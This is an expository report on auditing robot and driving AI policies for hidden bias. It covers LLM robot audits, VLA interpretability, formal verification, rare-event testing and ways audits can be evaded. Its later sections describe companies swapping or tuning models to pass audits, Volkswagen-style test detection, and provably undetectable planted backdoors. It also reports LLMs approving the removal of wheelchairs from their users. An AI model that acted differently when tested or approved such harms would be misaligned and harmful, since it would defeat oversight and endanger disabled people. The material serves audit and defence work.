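Some robots use a language model to choose their next action. In a method called SayCan, the robot has a list of actions described in words, and the language model estimates how likely each one is to follow the prompt. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues used a simplified version in which the robot takes the most probable action. Without moving a robot arm, they ran attribute-swap tests on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, both now several generations old, changing the person's gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability or age.

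One prompt described a factory robot that had to rate its trust in a co-worker. GPT-3.5 gave "low" a probability of more than 70% for people described as "mute" or "gypsy", but not for people described as "Romani", which refers to the same group as "gypsy". An auditor should therefore test several names for each group, because the choice of name can change the result.

Choosing the most probable action can magnify a small difference. For example, Mistral gave "low" trust a probability of about 35% for almost everyone, close to an even split between the three options, so a tiny shift could change the rating. The rating was low for Black people and Nigerians, but also for Americans.

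In other prompts, the robot had to choose between two people. The table shows the average probability of choosing the nondisabled person minus that of choosing the disabled person.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask someone to carry a heavy box | +0.98 | −0.33 |
| Ask someone to cook dinner | +0.67 | −0.35 |
| Ask someone to do the laundry | +0.66 | −0.25 |
| Ask someone to take notes | +0.30 | −0.40 |
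| Help a hotel guest with luggage | −0.97 | −0.28 |

GPT-3.5 almost always selected the nondisabled person to carry the box, even when the other person was deaf, although deafness does not affect lifting. Azeem and colleagues averaged over both orders of the two names, so name order cannot explain the result.

Mistral's results are harder to interpret because it also preferred other age descriptions, including "child" and "elderly", to "adult" for carrying the box. It may simply favour more specific descriptions. A placebo such as "a left-handed person" would help check this.

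In the revised version, published in a journal in 2025, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues keep the finding about trust and conclude that the models are unsafe for people in many protected groups. They also tested whether models would approve harmful requests. The models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane from its user, according to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025). Because the harm depends on who owns the object, a robot that treats a wheelchair like any other object can harm disabled people without having any information about them.

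Later audits include *Encoding Inequity* (2025), on caregiving robots, and *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng, 2026). Both concern robots directed by a language model, so neither shows how a VLA would move an arm.

### Instructions the arm barely needs

To check whether a VLA does what its instruction says, Grant and colleagues left the instruction blank. They tested π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and other models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

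| Model | Instruction | Goal tasks | Object tasks | Spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Normal | 90 | 92 | 88 |
| π0.5 | Blank | 6 | 22 | 62 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Normal | 99 | 99 | 92 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Blank | 12 | 96 | 58 |
| X-VLA | Normal | 99 | 99 | 96 |
| X-VLA | Blank | 10 | 60 | 48 |

The goal tasks all use the same scene, so only the instruction specifies the task, and the success rate collapses without it. In the object tasks, removing the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only three points, so the model must have learned in training which object to pick up in each scene.

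For an auditor, this is the same problem as a driving policy that hardly reacts to pedestrians. Suppose the auditor changes "bring my husband the soup" to "bring my wife the soup" and the arm behaves identically. If the arm would have fetched the soup with no instruction, the result is almost no evidence about bias. The auditor should also test a blank instruction, and use tasks that the arm fails when the instruction is blank.

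A blank instruction is also unlike anything in training, so part of the drop may come from its unfamiliarity rather than the missing meaning. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested milder changes as well as deleting the instruction. They replaced words with synonyms or broader terms, reversed directions such as "left", or named an object that was not in the scene. For 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations, they compared the movements that π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 predicted with the recorded ones.

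Both models reacted strongly to the blank instruction and especially to reversed directions, but comparatively little to instructions that named an absent object. A policy that reacts weakly to a request for an absent object is probably choosing its target from the scene. Wulff and Cangelosi caution that their method shows whether an instruction influences the action, not whether the model interprets the instruction correctly. They also did not test whether the arm completed its tasks.

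The strong reaction to directions could distort a bias test. If one request contains "the man on the left" and the other "the woman on the right", a difference in movement may come from the directions rather than the person's sex. The auditor should leave directions out or use the same ones in both requests.

### Movements tied to a place

Robot arm policies can also depend on the exact positions of objects. Grant and colleagues describe a policy that reliably put a can of soup in a basket. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy put the soup on the floor. They cite earlier tests in which moving the objects slightly cut the success rates of two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, to zero on every LIBERO task. The success rate of π0.5 was at most 38%.

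Researchers recorded π0.5's activations during one task and wrote them into the network while the arm faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm repeated the path from the recorded task. The figure was 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, a small model. The main score measures which of the two paths the movement resembles more, so an arm that followed neither could also score around 50%.

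The result for π0.5 is less surprising than it looks, because at every time step the team overwrote the last two layers of the part that generates movements. This is close to writing in the old movement directly, so the arm had little chance to respond to the new scene. Moving the basket is better evidence of what the policy does without interference.

Another experiment left π0.5's instruction blank but restored the activations that the model's vision-language part had produced with the correct instruction. Success on the goal tasks rose from 6% to 80%. The information about what to do therefore passes through that part of the network, so auditors should look there for effects of a request's wording.

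The team also tested a physical arm, a UR10e. Injected activations made it carry out the recorded task instead of the requested one in all 26 trials in one orientation and in 18 of 26 in another. It never did so without the injection or when the team injected a random direction. When they moved the original block 10–15 cm, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials, where it either grasped nothing or picked up whatever block was there.

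Such a habit could disadvantage people even if the policy has no representation of who they are. Suppose everyone who received a cup in the training demonstrations was standing. The arm might hold the cup out at the height of a standing person's hand, where a wheelchair user could not reach it. Hand height would be a proxy for disability. The auditor could ask a nondisabled person to sit on an ordinary chair as high as the wheelchair seat. If the arm fails in the same way, the person's seated height is the likely cause, and the developer should add demonstrations with seated people.

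### What the arm did when researchers changed a feature

Other studies changed much smaller parts of the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose output corresponded to words such as "fast" and "slow". They set groups of 10 or 20 of these neurons to a fixed value while OpenVLA carried out ten simulated tasks. The end of the arm moved 28% further on average when they fixed the "fast" groups than when they fixed the "slow" groups. They also report steering a physical arm.

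Häon and colleagues found that training a vision-language model to output movements repurposed fewer than a quarter of the neurons they studied, while many others still represented recognisable concepts. This is their most important finding for a bias audit, because associations about people from the original model could survive in the same way. Their steering experiments did not test that possibility, as they concerned speed, height and direction.

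*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) offers the closest template for a social test. In its experiment, two objects sat at opposite ends of a table, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) called MolmoAct2 was told to pick up one of them. Editing a few of the model's internal features, without changing the image or the instruction, redirected its predicted movement towards the other object. These features can have several dimensions, unlike those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE).

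At three places in the network, editing a small number of features reproduced most of the effect of replacing the whole activation. At the word for the object, an average of about two features reproduced 84% of the effect. At the image regions, about 20 features reproduced 85%. Near the output, where the model represents the target's position, a single feature reproduced almost all of it. An auditor could use the same edits on a scene with two people instead of objects to test whether a preference depends on the request, a person's appearance or where the person sits.

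As with the GTRS driving planner, replacing activations with an SAE's approximation can change behaviour even if nobody edits a feature. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in OpenVLA. The approximation preserved at least 91% of the variation in the activations, but the success rate fell from 68% to between 0% and 35%, depending on the layer. OpenVLA picks each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can select the wrong value, and these errors add up. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, was barely affected.

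Jin and colleagues therefore added only the difference that an edit made:

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z),

where h is the original activation, z and z′ are the feature values before and after the edit, and Dec turns features back into activations. Anything the SAE failed to capture stays in h. On OpenVLA, suppressing single features linked to events such as a grasp then lowered success. In π0.5, single edits to the vision-language part had little effect, while the part that generates movements failed under almost any edit chosen by their feature scores. If so many different edits break the arm, a failure says little about what any one feature represents.

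### General or memorised?

An auditor who finds a feature for skin tone or a wheelchair in one room needs to know whether it also works in another room. Swann and colleagues studied this in early 2026 with SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA. According to the summary in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026), most features were memorised, meaning that they were active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. At most one in ten features was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 were. Swann and colleagues also changed features in π0.5 on a physical robot, which altered which object the arm chose when the instruction was blank.

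Ahmed and colleagues argue that Swann and colleagues found a low share of general features because they averaged all the activations from a frame before training the SAE, which mixes the image, the instruction and the planned movement. Results from Grant and colleagues support this concern. When they averaged π0.5's activations over the steps of a planned movement, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the SAE rebuilt the averages accurately.

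Ahmed and colleagues instead kept every position separate and named a feature only if the name still fitted in new episodes. They then held single features at a high value in OpenVLA. For 12 of 14 kinds of motion, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named way rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random features of equal strength did not have this effect. This is good evidence that some motion features are general, but a movement such as "down" occurs in almost every episode. There would be far fewer examples from which a model could learn a general feature for one kind of person.

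If such a feature is memorised, an audit in an unfamiliar laboratory could miss it. For instance, an arm trained in several homes might have learned to slow down around one resident's wheelchair in their kitchen, but the feature might stay inactive around a different wheelchair in a test room. The auditor should therefore include scenes that resemble the training data, which requires the developer's help.

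Ahmed and colleagues used their features to detect failures while the arm was working. In their example, the gripper closes too early to pick up a bowl. If the feature for "about to close" is active but the feature for "near the bowl" is not, the system reports an early decision to close rather than a misjudged position. On π0.5, the named features separated failed from successful attempts slightly better than the full activations did (0.991 against 0.988, where 1 is perfect) and gave half as many false alarms.

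Such an alarm would probably miss a hidden social criterion because it learns from failed attempts, and an arm that hands someone a cup half a second late has still succeeded. The researchers also chose the possible feature names before looking at the activations, so a feature for a person's age could be named "age" only if that word was on the list. Grant and colleagues' catalogue has the same gap, since its 79 concepts cover motion, objects and space.

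### Putting two people at the table

An auditor could adapt the two-object test by seating two people at opposite ends of the table and telling the arm to "hand over the cup". Both people would hold their hands at the same height and swap seats at random. If neither has a better claim to the cup, a policy that ignores personal features should choose each person about half the time. Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split takes about 780 trials. These should involve many pairs of people, since the two people in any one pair may differ in clothing or posture.

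Swapping the two people's seats between trials prevents a habit of reaching left from looking like a preference for one person, but it can also hide that the arm is ignoring both people. An arm that always reaches left will choose each person equally often. The auditor should report how often the arm chose each seat. If it nearly always chose the same seat, the test cannot support a finding of equal treatment.

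Jin and colleagues found that changing one feature could alter an arm's motion in ways that success rates did not capture. So the auditor should also record the arm's speed, its distance from each person and the time until it releases the cup. A difference in any of these measurements would be evidence that the action depends on the person, even if everyone gets the cup.

If the test finds a preference and the developer can link it to an internal feature, the developer may be able to trace it to the training data. The MolmoAct2 study did this for a harmless behaviour, recovery from a failed attempt. It identified the training material most closely associated with the behaviour, and excluding about 1.4% of the material from fine-tuning removed the behaviour. A developer could try the same with a preference for some people over others, then repeat the two-person test on the retrained arm.

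## Can the absence of a criterion be proved?

Tests of a car or a robot arm cover only the scenes that someone tried, while a formal proof covers every scene in a stated range. Researchers have proved properties of small aircraft-control networks since 2017. It is difficult even to state what to prove about a policy that drives from camera images.

### A property of two runs

The auditor wants to prove that the policy does not depend on the forbidden feature. For every scene x in the range and every pair of values f and f′,

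π(x, f) = π(x, f′).

Tiny differences don't matter, so in practice the auditor tries to prove that the two actions never differ by more than a chosen tolerance ε.

No single run can violate this property, because moderate braking is a fault only if the car would have braked harder for someone else in the same place. Computer scientists call a property of several runs a hyperproperty. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, turn it into an ordinary property by placing two copies of the network side by side. If a layer has weights W, the same layer of the combined network has weights

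[ W 0 ]
[ 0 W ]

and the zeros keep the copies from affecting each other. A final layer computes the difference between their outputs.

A verifier, a program that checks properties of networks, then searches for inputs that make this difference larger than ε. If it finds some, the counterexample is a pair of runs, as *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) notes. Anyone with the policy can repeat those runs. If the verifier shows that no such inputs exist, the property is proved. It may also run out of time, leaving the property neither proved nor disproved.

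### A policy small enough to check by hand

Suppose a policy brakes with a share of its full force given by

b = max(0, 0.8h + 0.1a − 0.3),

where h is the hazard, from 0 to 1, and a is the forbidden feature, either 0 or 1. An auditor who tests hazards up to 0.25 finds no difference, because the policy doesn't brake for anyone in that range. More tests there would not help.

A verifier can cover every hazard by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU, the function max(0, ·), is inactive when it outputs zero and active when it passes its input on. With one ReLU in each copy, there are four cases, and the difference is a linear formula in each.

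| Copy with a = 0 | Copy with a = 1 | Hazards | Difference in braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 to 0.25 | 0 |
| Inactive | Active | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.8h − 0.2, rising to 0.1 |
| Active | Active | 0.375 to 1 | 0.1 |
| Active | Inactive | None | Impossible |

The maximum difference is therefore 0.1. If full braking is 8 m/s², then at a hazard of 0.5 the car slows at 0.8 m/s² for one person and 1.6 m/s² for the other. Starting at 8 m/s, it needs 40 m to stop for the first person and 20 m for the second.

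A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, and two copies can have up to 2²ⁿ, so verifiers avoid listing them all. They first calculate a rough upper limit on the difference between the two copies' outputs. Over all hazards, one copy outputs between 0 and 0.5 and the other between 0 and 0.6, so if the verifier ignores that both copies receive the same hazard, the limit is 0.6. Splitting the hazards into ten equal ranges lowers it to 0.18, and a hundred ranges lower it to 0.108. The verifier can stop as soon as the limit falls below ε.

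### From days to minutes

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that there is no conflict. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

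Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They also proved a property concerning distant, slow aircraft for 41 networks, using 4.6 days of computing time in total, but the verifier timed out on the other four.

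They also found violations, including an input on which a network disagreed with the original table and so needed retraining. In another, 35 networks could rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice even when the other aircraft was far away, because they tended to repeat their previous advice. The developers judged this acceptable. A verifier can find such a dependence, but people have to decide whether it matters.

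These properties concern single runs. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove that a small change to any input has only a small effect, using two copies of the network side by side, but succeeded only on small networks. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) reports that later work has made proofs over the whole input space feasible.

ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 s per query, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. The table shows how many queries the best tool decided on this and other benchmarks.

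| Network | Parameters | What the proof covers | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to given images | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to given images | 160 of 200 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | Small ranges of five generator settings | 20 of 21 |
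| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to given images | 18 of 18 |

The tools found violations in 36 of the 45 traffic-sign queries and left the other nine undecided. The VGGNet-16 proofs show that a network's size alone does not rule out a proof, but each one covers only images close to one original image. The driving model Alpamayo 1.5 has about 70 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16.

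Some of the competition's queries already compare two runs. One benchmark contains networks for databases and video streaming, with up to 37 million parameters, and some of its queries require a larger input to produce a larger output. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 194 queries in that benchmark. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a standard query format, now lets one query refer to several copies of a network, which makes paired-run queries easier for auditors to write.

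Verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at every step. An auditor should run at least two independent verifiers before relying on a proof.

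### Proofs about loans and incomes

Researchers have applied paired-run proofs to fairness, mainly in small networks that take tabular personal data as input. In *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) work backwards from each decision to the inputs that produce it, then delete the sensitive feature from the description of those inputs. For example, if the same loan application then appears under both "approve" and "deny", two applicants who differ only in that feature can get different decisions.

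Urban and colleagues tested their method partly on credit data in which they had planted a bias against people aged 60 and over who asked for more than €1,000. For loans above that amount, networks trained on the biased data treated people differently by age in a median of 23% of the input space. Networks trained on unbiased data still did so in about 7%. Urban and colleagues attribute this remaining bias to the training process, so unbiased training data does not prove that a network is unbiased.

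The method covered less of the input space as networks grew. In one series of tests with a 13-hour limit, it covered the whole space for a network with 10 hidden neurons, at most 89% for one with 20, and at most 37% for one with 40.

In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) checked 25 networks that predicted credit risk, income or whether a bank's customer would open a deposit. They used two copies of each network and removed neurons that could not become active in the input region under study. With a limit of 30 minutes per network, they found violations in 19. A longer limit revealed violations in three more and left three undecided. They could not certify any whole network, but they did certify parts. In one credit network, 199 of 201 regions were free of differences by sex.

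One of their counterexamples is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in race. The network predicts different outcomes for them, but such people hardly exist. Biswas and Rajan's tool lets an auditor exclude implausible cases by narrowing the input range, but a manufacturer could choose a range that hides a real problem. The toy policy above would pass if the manufacturer limited the proof to hazards up to 0.25, so the auditor has to review the range as carefully as the proof.

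*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out that proving a network is biased does not repair it, and proposes building a guarantee of fairness into training instead. Khedr and Shoukry had earlier trained networks with a penalty for the largest possible difference in how the network treats similar people. They report that this improved fairness over the whole input space by up to 96% without a significant loss of accuracy.

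### Cameras have no input for skin tone

A loan network can receive sex or race as a separate number, so a verifier can change that number and hold the other inputs fixed. A camera supplies only pixels. To specify that a driving policy ignores skin tone, an auditor would need to define every pair of images that differ only in skin tone, across all streets, postures and lighting, and nobody knows how to write that definition.

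An auditor could instead put an image generator G in front of the policy. G would take a few numbers z that describe the scene and a number s for skin tone, and the verifier would compare π(G(z, s)) with π(G(z, s′)). The competition includes similar set-ups without people. In one, a generator takes a distance and four other numbers and draws a car ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. In another, a controller uses generated images to guide an aircraft along a taxiway, and nine tools decided all 60 queries.

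Such a proof covers only the images that the image generator G can produce. Four or five input numbers cannot describe every street, and if G renders dark skin unrealistically, the proof applies to those images and not to real people. The auditor would still have to test the policy on real photographs.

The other approach starts from a real photograph and lets each pixel change slightly. One of the competition's new benchmarks allows changes of 1, 2 or 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. The two patches of skin in the earlier lighting example differ by about 77 steps, so a proof for 8 steps does not cover a change from one skin tone to the other. A benchmark for indoor robots covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

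For a single frame, the auditor could ask a narrower question by blending a light and a dark repaint of the same person:

pixel = (1 − t) × light + t × dark.

The verifier would then have to check only one variable, t, between 0 and 1. A proof would apply to every blend between the two repaints, but only in that frame. Running the policy at a hundred values of t would give nearly the same assurance and would also work for policies too large to verify.

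### Keeping the feature from the planner

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by design. In the two-stage policy described earlier, a = P(D(o)), suppose the detector D passes the planner P only a list of positions, sizes and speeds. P then treats two people the same whenever D returns the same list for both. If P chooses at random among paths, each path has the same probability in both cases. This guarantee follows from the structure, so it needs no verifier and holds for a planner of any size. ACAS Xu has the same advantage because none of its five inputs describes who is aboard the other aircraft.

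But D may not return the same list for light and dark repaints of the same person. If it detects dark-skinned pedestrians late, the planner brakes late for them. D might also estimate someone's distance or speed wrongly. If the list includes D's confidence in each detection, the planner can respond to any group that D detects with lower confidence. The auditor no longer has to test the planner for direct use of skin tone, but does have to compare D's lists for the two repaints.

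Proxies can also remain in the list. Urban and colleagues give the example of a credit network that does not receive the applicant's race but uses their ZIP code instead. For a planner, height can stand in for age and walking speed for disability. Position on a map could stand in for ethnicity if the planner learned to leave less room in some neighbourhoods. The simulator policy PlanT 2.0 plans from such a list, yet it responded differently to an emergency vehicle and an ordinary car, so the list must have contained something that distinguished them.

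Formal proof is more practical for such a planner than for a camera policy, because the planner receives height and speed as separate inputs. An auditor could ask whether the car ever brakes later for a person 1.8 m tall than for one 1.2 m tall in the same place and moving at the same speed. Some difference might be justified for children, but the proof would show how large the difference can get.

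The number of inputs still limits what can be proved. A list of 20 road users with five numbers each has 100 inputs, while the competition's proofs covering every state of a control system involve only two to six. So the auditor would have to fix most of the scene and vary one pedestrian at a time.

A system with very few inputs may not need a neural network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compresses the original ACAS Xu table into a graph of yes-or-no decisions and checks properties directly on the graph, such as whether the system reports no conflict whenever a slower aircraft approaches from behind.

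Withholding information can also make a car drive worse. A list of positions, sizes and speeds leaves out where a pedestrian is looking and what a police officer is signalling. In the earlier speed model, the best speed is inversely proportional to the chance that someone steps out. Suppose that chance is 1.5% for people looking at a phone and 0.5% for everyone else, and that half the people at the kerb are looking at a phone. A planner that cannot tell the two groups apart uses the average, 1%, and passes everyone at 8 m/s. If it could, it would slow to 5.3 m/s for phone users, which would shorten the car's stopping distance from 4 m to 1.8 m.

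A brief search found no study that measures this drawback on real roads. In the CARLA tests described earlier, PlanT 2.0 did best of the trained policies on standard routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on the changed routes. PlanT 2.0 also used a list without detection errors, which no real car has.

Developers could recover some of the lost performance by adding entries to the list, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at the car. Each new entry needs its own audit, because a gaze detector that is less accurate on darker-skinned faces would bring skin tone back into the planner's input.

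## Could a criterion stay out of sight during the audit?

Nobody can yet prove that a camera-based driving policy ignores skin tone on every street, so auditors mostly have to rely on tests. A policy with a hidden criterion can pass them if the criterion acts only in conditions so rare that the tests never include them, or if the manufacturer has arranged for the tests to come out well. More testing helps with rare conditions, but it may do little against a dishonest manufacturer.

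### What zero failures can show

Suppose an auditor simulates the crossing with a light-skinned and a dark-skinned version of the same pedestrian. A run fails if the car brakes at least 0.2 s later for one than for the other. If a share p of scenes would fail, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is the value at which the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is 5%. This limit is about 3/n, so after 3,000 runs without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

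A fleet can still produce many failures at that rate. In the invented fleet described earlier, 12,000 encounters a day involve the affected group, so at 0.1% the vehicles could brake late 12 times a day. To bring the limit down to one a day, the auditor would need 36,000 runs without a failure.

Some conditions are much rarer than one in a thousand. A policy might brake late for dark-skinned pedestrians only at night (one encounter in 5), in rain (one in 10), with headlights behind the person (one in 20) and a pram in front of them (one in 100). If these conditions are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 encounters. The chance that 10,000 random tests include the combination at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 300,000 tests. The fleet would encounter a dark-skinned pedestrian in these conditions about once every eight days.

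All these figures assume independent runs, so a large test count can mislead if many of the tests are effectively the same. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 generated scenarios of which only four were distinct, because the rest differed only in objects irrelevant to the driving. If no run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 5.6% for 52 independent runs but 53% for four.

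### Searching where failures are likely

An auditor can find rare failures faster by making them more common in the tests. In importance sampling, the auditor draws scenes from a distribution q(x) that favours suspect conditions, instead of the real-world distribution p(x), and gives each failure the weight

W(x) = p(x)/q(x).

To estimate the real failure rate, auditors divide the sum of these weights by the number of runs. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses this method to estimate crash rates, making one critical nearby vehicle drive more dangerously than usual while the others drive normally.

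Suppose the auditor includes the combination of night, rain, headlights and pram in one test out of 100 and weights each such failure by 0.001. About 100 of 10,000 tests will contain the combination. If the car brakes late in 50 of them, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001 / 10,000, or one encounter in 200,000.

This works only if the auditor suspects the right conditions. If the auditor favours other scenes and makes the combination half as common as on real roads, the chance of meeting it in 10,000 tests falls from 9.5% to 4.9%. The estimate would still be correct on average across repeated audits, but it would be zero in most of them. The 3/n limit also does not apply to weighted runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes a guarantee for a finite number of weighted runs, but such limits generally get looser as the largest possible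 weight grows.

Subset simulation, which *From Research to Practice* (2026) describes in a review of driving tests, finds rare failures in steps. The auditor could first look for scenes where the two braking times differ by 0.04 s, then vary those scenes to find differences of 0.08 s, and so on up to 0.2 s. If one scene in ten passes each of the five steps, the failure rate is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and a few thousand runs are enough to estimate it. But the method needs small differences that lead towards large ones, and a policy that treats everyone alike until a particular coat appears has none. Practitioners in the review also called the number of dimensions in a driving scene a key limitation. Just 20 yes-or-no conditions have more than a million combinations.

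Other methods only look for failures. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes adaptive stress testing, which trains a program to find the most likely ways for a system to fail. It notes that neither stress testing nor estimates of failure probability guarantee performance, because they don't necessarily cover every scenario. A search that finds nothing doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate. An auditor with 10,000 runs could therefore use 7,000 for the search and choose the other 3,000 at random, which preserves the 0.1% limit.

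An auditor who has the model's weights can also alter the model. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, changed a model's weights to make a rare output more frequent, then corrected for the change. They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion, in models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. These events come from randomness in the model's own choices, so the method might suit a policy that picks at random among paths, but it would not find a rare street scene.

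### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a vehicle that behaved differently during official tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads, using portable equipment. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. Both were under the limit when the California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested them in its laboratory.

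The third car stayed within the limit on most of the same kinds of road, so faulty equipment is an unlikely explanation. The measurements still could not show why the other two cars polluted more outside the laboratory. Regulators investigated and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to defeat the tests. The software recognised an emissions test and turned on full emission controls only then, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States had it, some from the 2009 model year. CARB (2015) told Volkswagen that regulators had found evidence of such software in its larger engines within six weeks of starting to screen for it.

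Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) later examined the software directly in *How They Did It*. They analysed 926 versions of the engine-control program and found a potential defeat device in 406, spanning eight years. In 268 of those, test recognition could affect a system that reduces nitrogen oxides, and they confirmed that it did in 247. Their method was at least a hundred times faster than a laboratory test. But it looked for one known kind of device, so they had to find a different kind, in a Fiat, by hand.

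Contag and colleagues could find the devices by reading code because engineers had written the rules. A trained driving network has no line of code that checks for a test, but the ordinary software around it might. An auditor can read the part of that software that selects which network runs and sets its thresholds. Contag and colleagues also found strong evidence that a supplier, Bosch, had created the devices and that the carmakers had enabled them, so an auditor may need the supplier's code as well as the manufacturer's.

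The comparison between laboratory and road is easier to apply to driving policies. A car might brake equally promptly for everyone in the official test but 0.2 s later for one group on the street. Under the assumptions used earlier for roadside tests, about 100 encounters per group would reveal such a delay. The difference between the two settings could be unintended, because a test track with dummies looks unlike a street and a learned policy may react to that. The auditor should therefore stage the same crossing with the same actors in both places, without announcing the street test.

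### Passing with one model and deploying another

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that auditors usually have to give notice, which lets a company change its model for the duration of the audit. A company can also keep every answer the auditor saw and change the rest. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far this could go for yes-or-no decisions. If the two groups have s cases each, the gap between them can still grow by

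(N − B)/s,

where N is the number of decisions the company would want to change and B the number of cases the auditor checks.

Suppose there are 10,000 scenes, 5,000 with each group, and a policy yields in 95% of the scenes with each. To create the largest possible gap, the company would change 250 refusals to yields in one group and 4,750 yields to refusals in the other, so N is 5,000. Even if the auditor chooses the best 1,000 scenes to check, the gap can still grow by 80 percentage points. With 4,000 checks, it can grow by 20 points.

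This is a worst case, because the formula lets the company choose any decision for every unchecked scene. The gaps grew by less when Verma and colleagues tried it with actual classifiers. But a manufacturer might need a change of only a few points to hide a bias, and a larger test set reduced the possible manipulation without eliminating it.

One defence is for the auditor to hide which tests count. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the company answers a large set of queries without knowing which ones the auditor will use. Suppose the auditor uses 500 of 10,000 scenes, with both sets split evenly between two groups, and the company wants to hide a 20-point gap between the groups. It would have to falsify 50 answers if it knew which 500 scenes counted, but 1,000 if it didn't. The auditor may catch any of these false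 answers by running the same scene on a car bought from a dealer.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some deliberately planted behaviour cannot feasibly be found by testing, whatever scenes the auditor chooses. The result does not apply to a bias that a network picked up from ordinary driving data, since nobody designed that bias to escape detection.

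### What each level of access adds

An auditor who can only send inputs to the policy and read its outputs has query access, also called black-box access. More access allows other tests.

| Access | What an auditor can do with it | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Swap people, edit images, run simulations | Conditions nobody tried |
| Fleet logs | Compare audit and road, find rare scenes to replay | Anything the cars did not record |
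| Weights | Use probes and steering, search with gradients, attempt proofs | Features spread across the network |
| Training data | Count examples of each group, look for biased human driving | What the network learned from the data |
| Staff and documents | Learn of known faults, earlier tests and design shortcuts | What staff don't know or don't tell |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone are not enough. A system has far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. With only queries, they also cannot test components separately, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the system's answers to them while leaving the underlying fault in place. With the weights, an auditor can calculate how to change each pixel to make a failure more likely. At the crossing, the auditor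 could use this method to find the street scene that most increases the difference in braking delay between two versions of a pedestrian.

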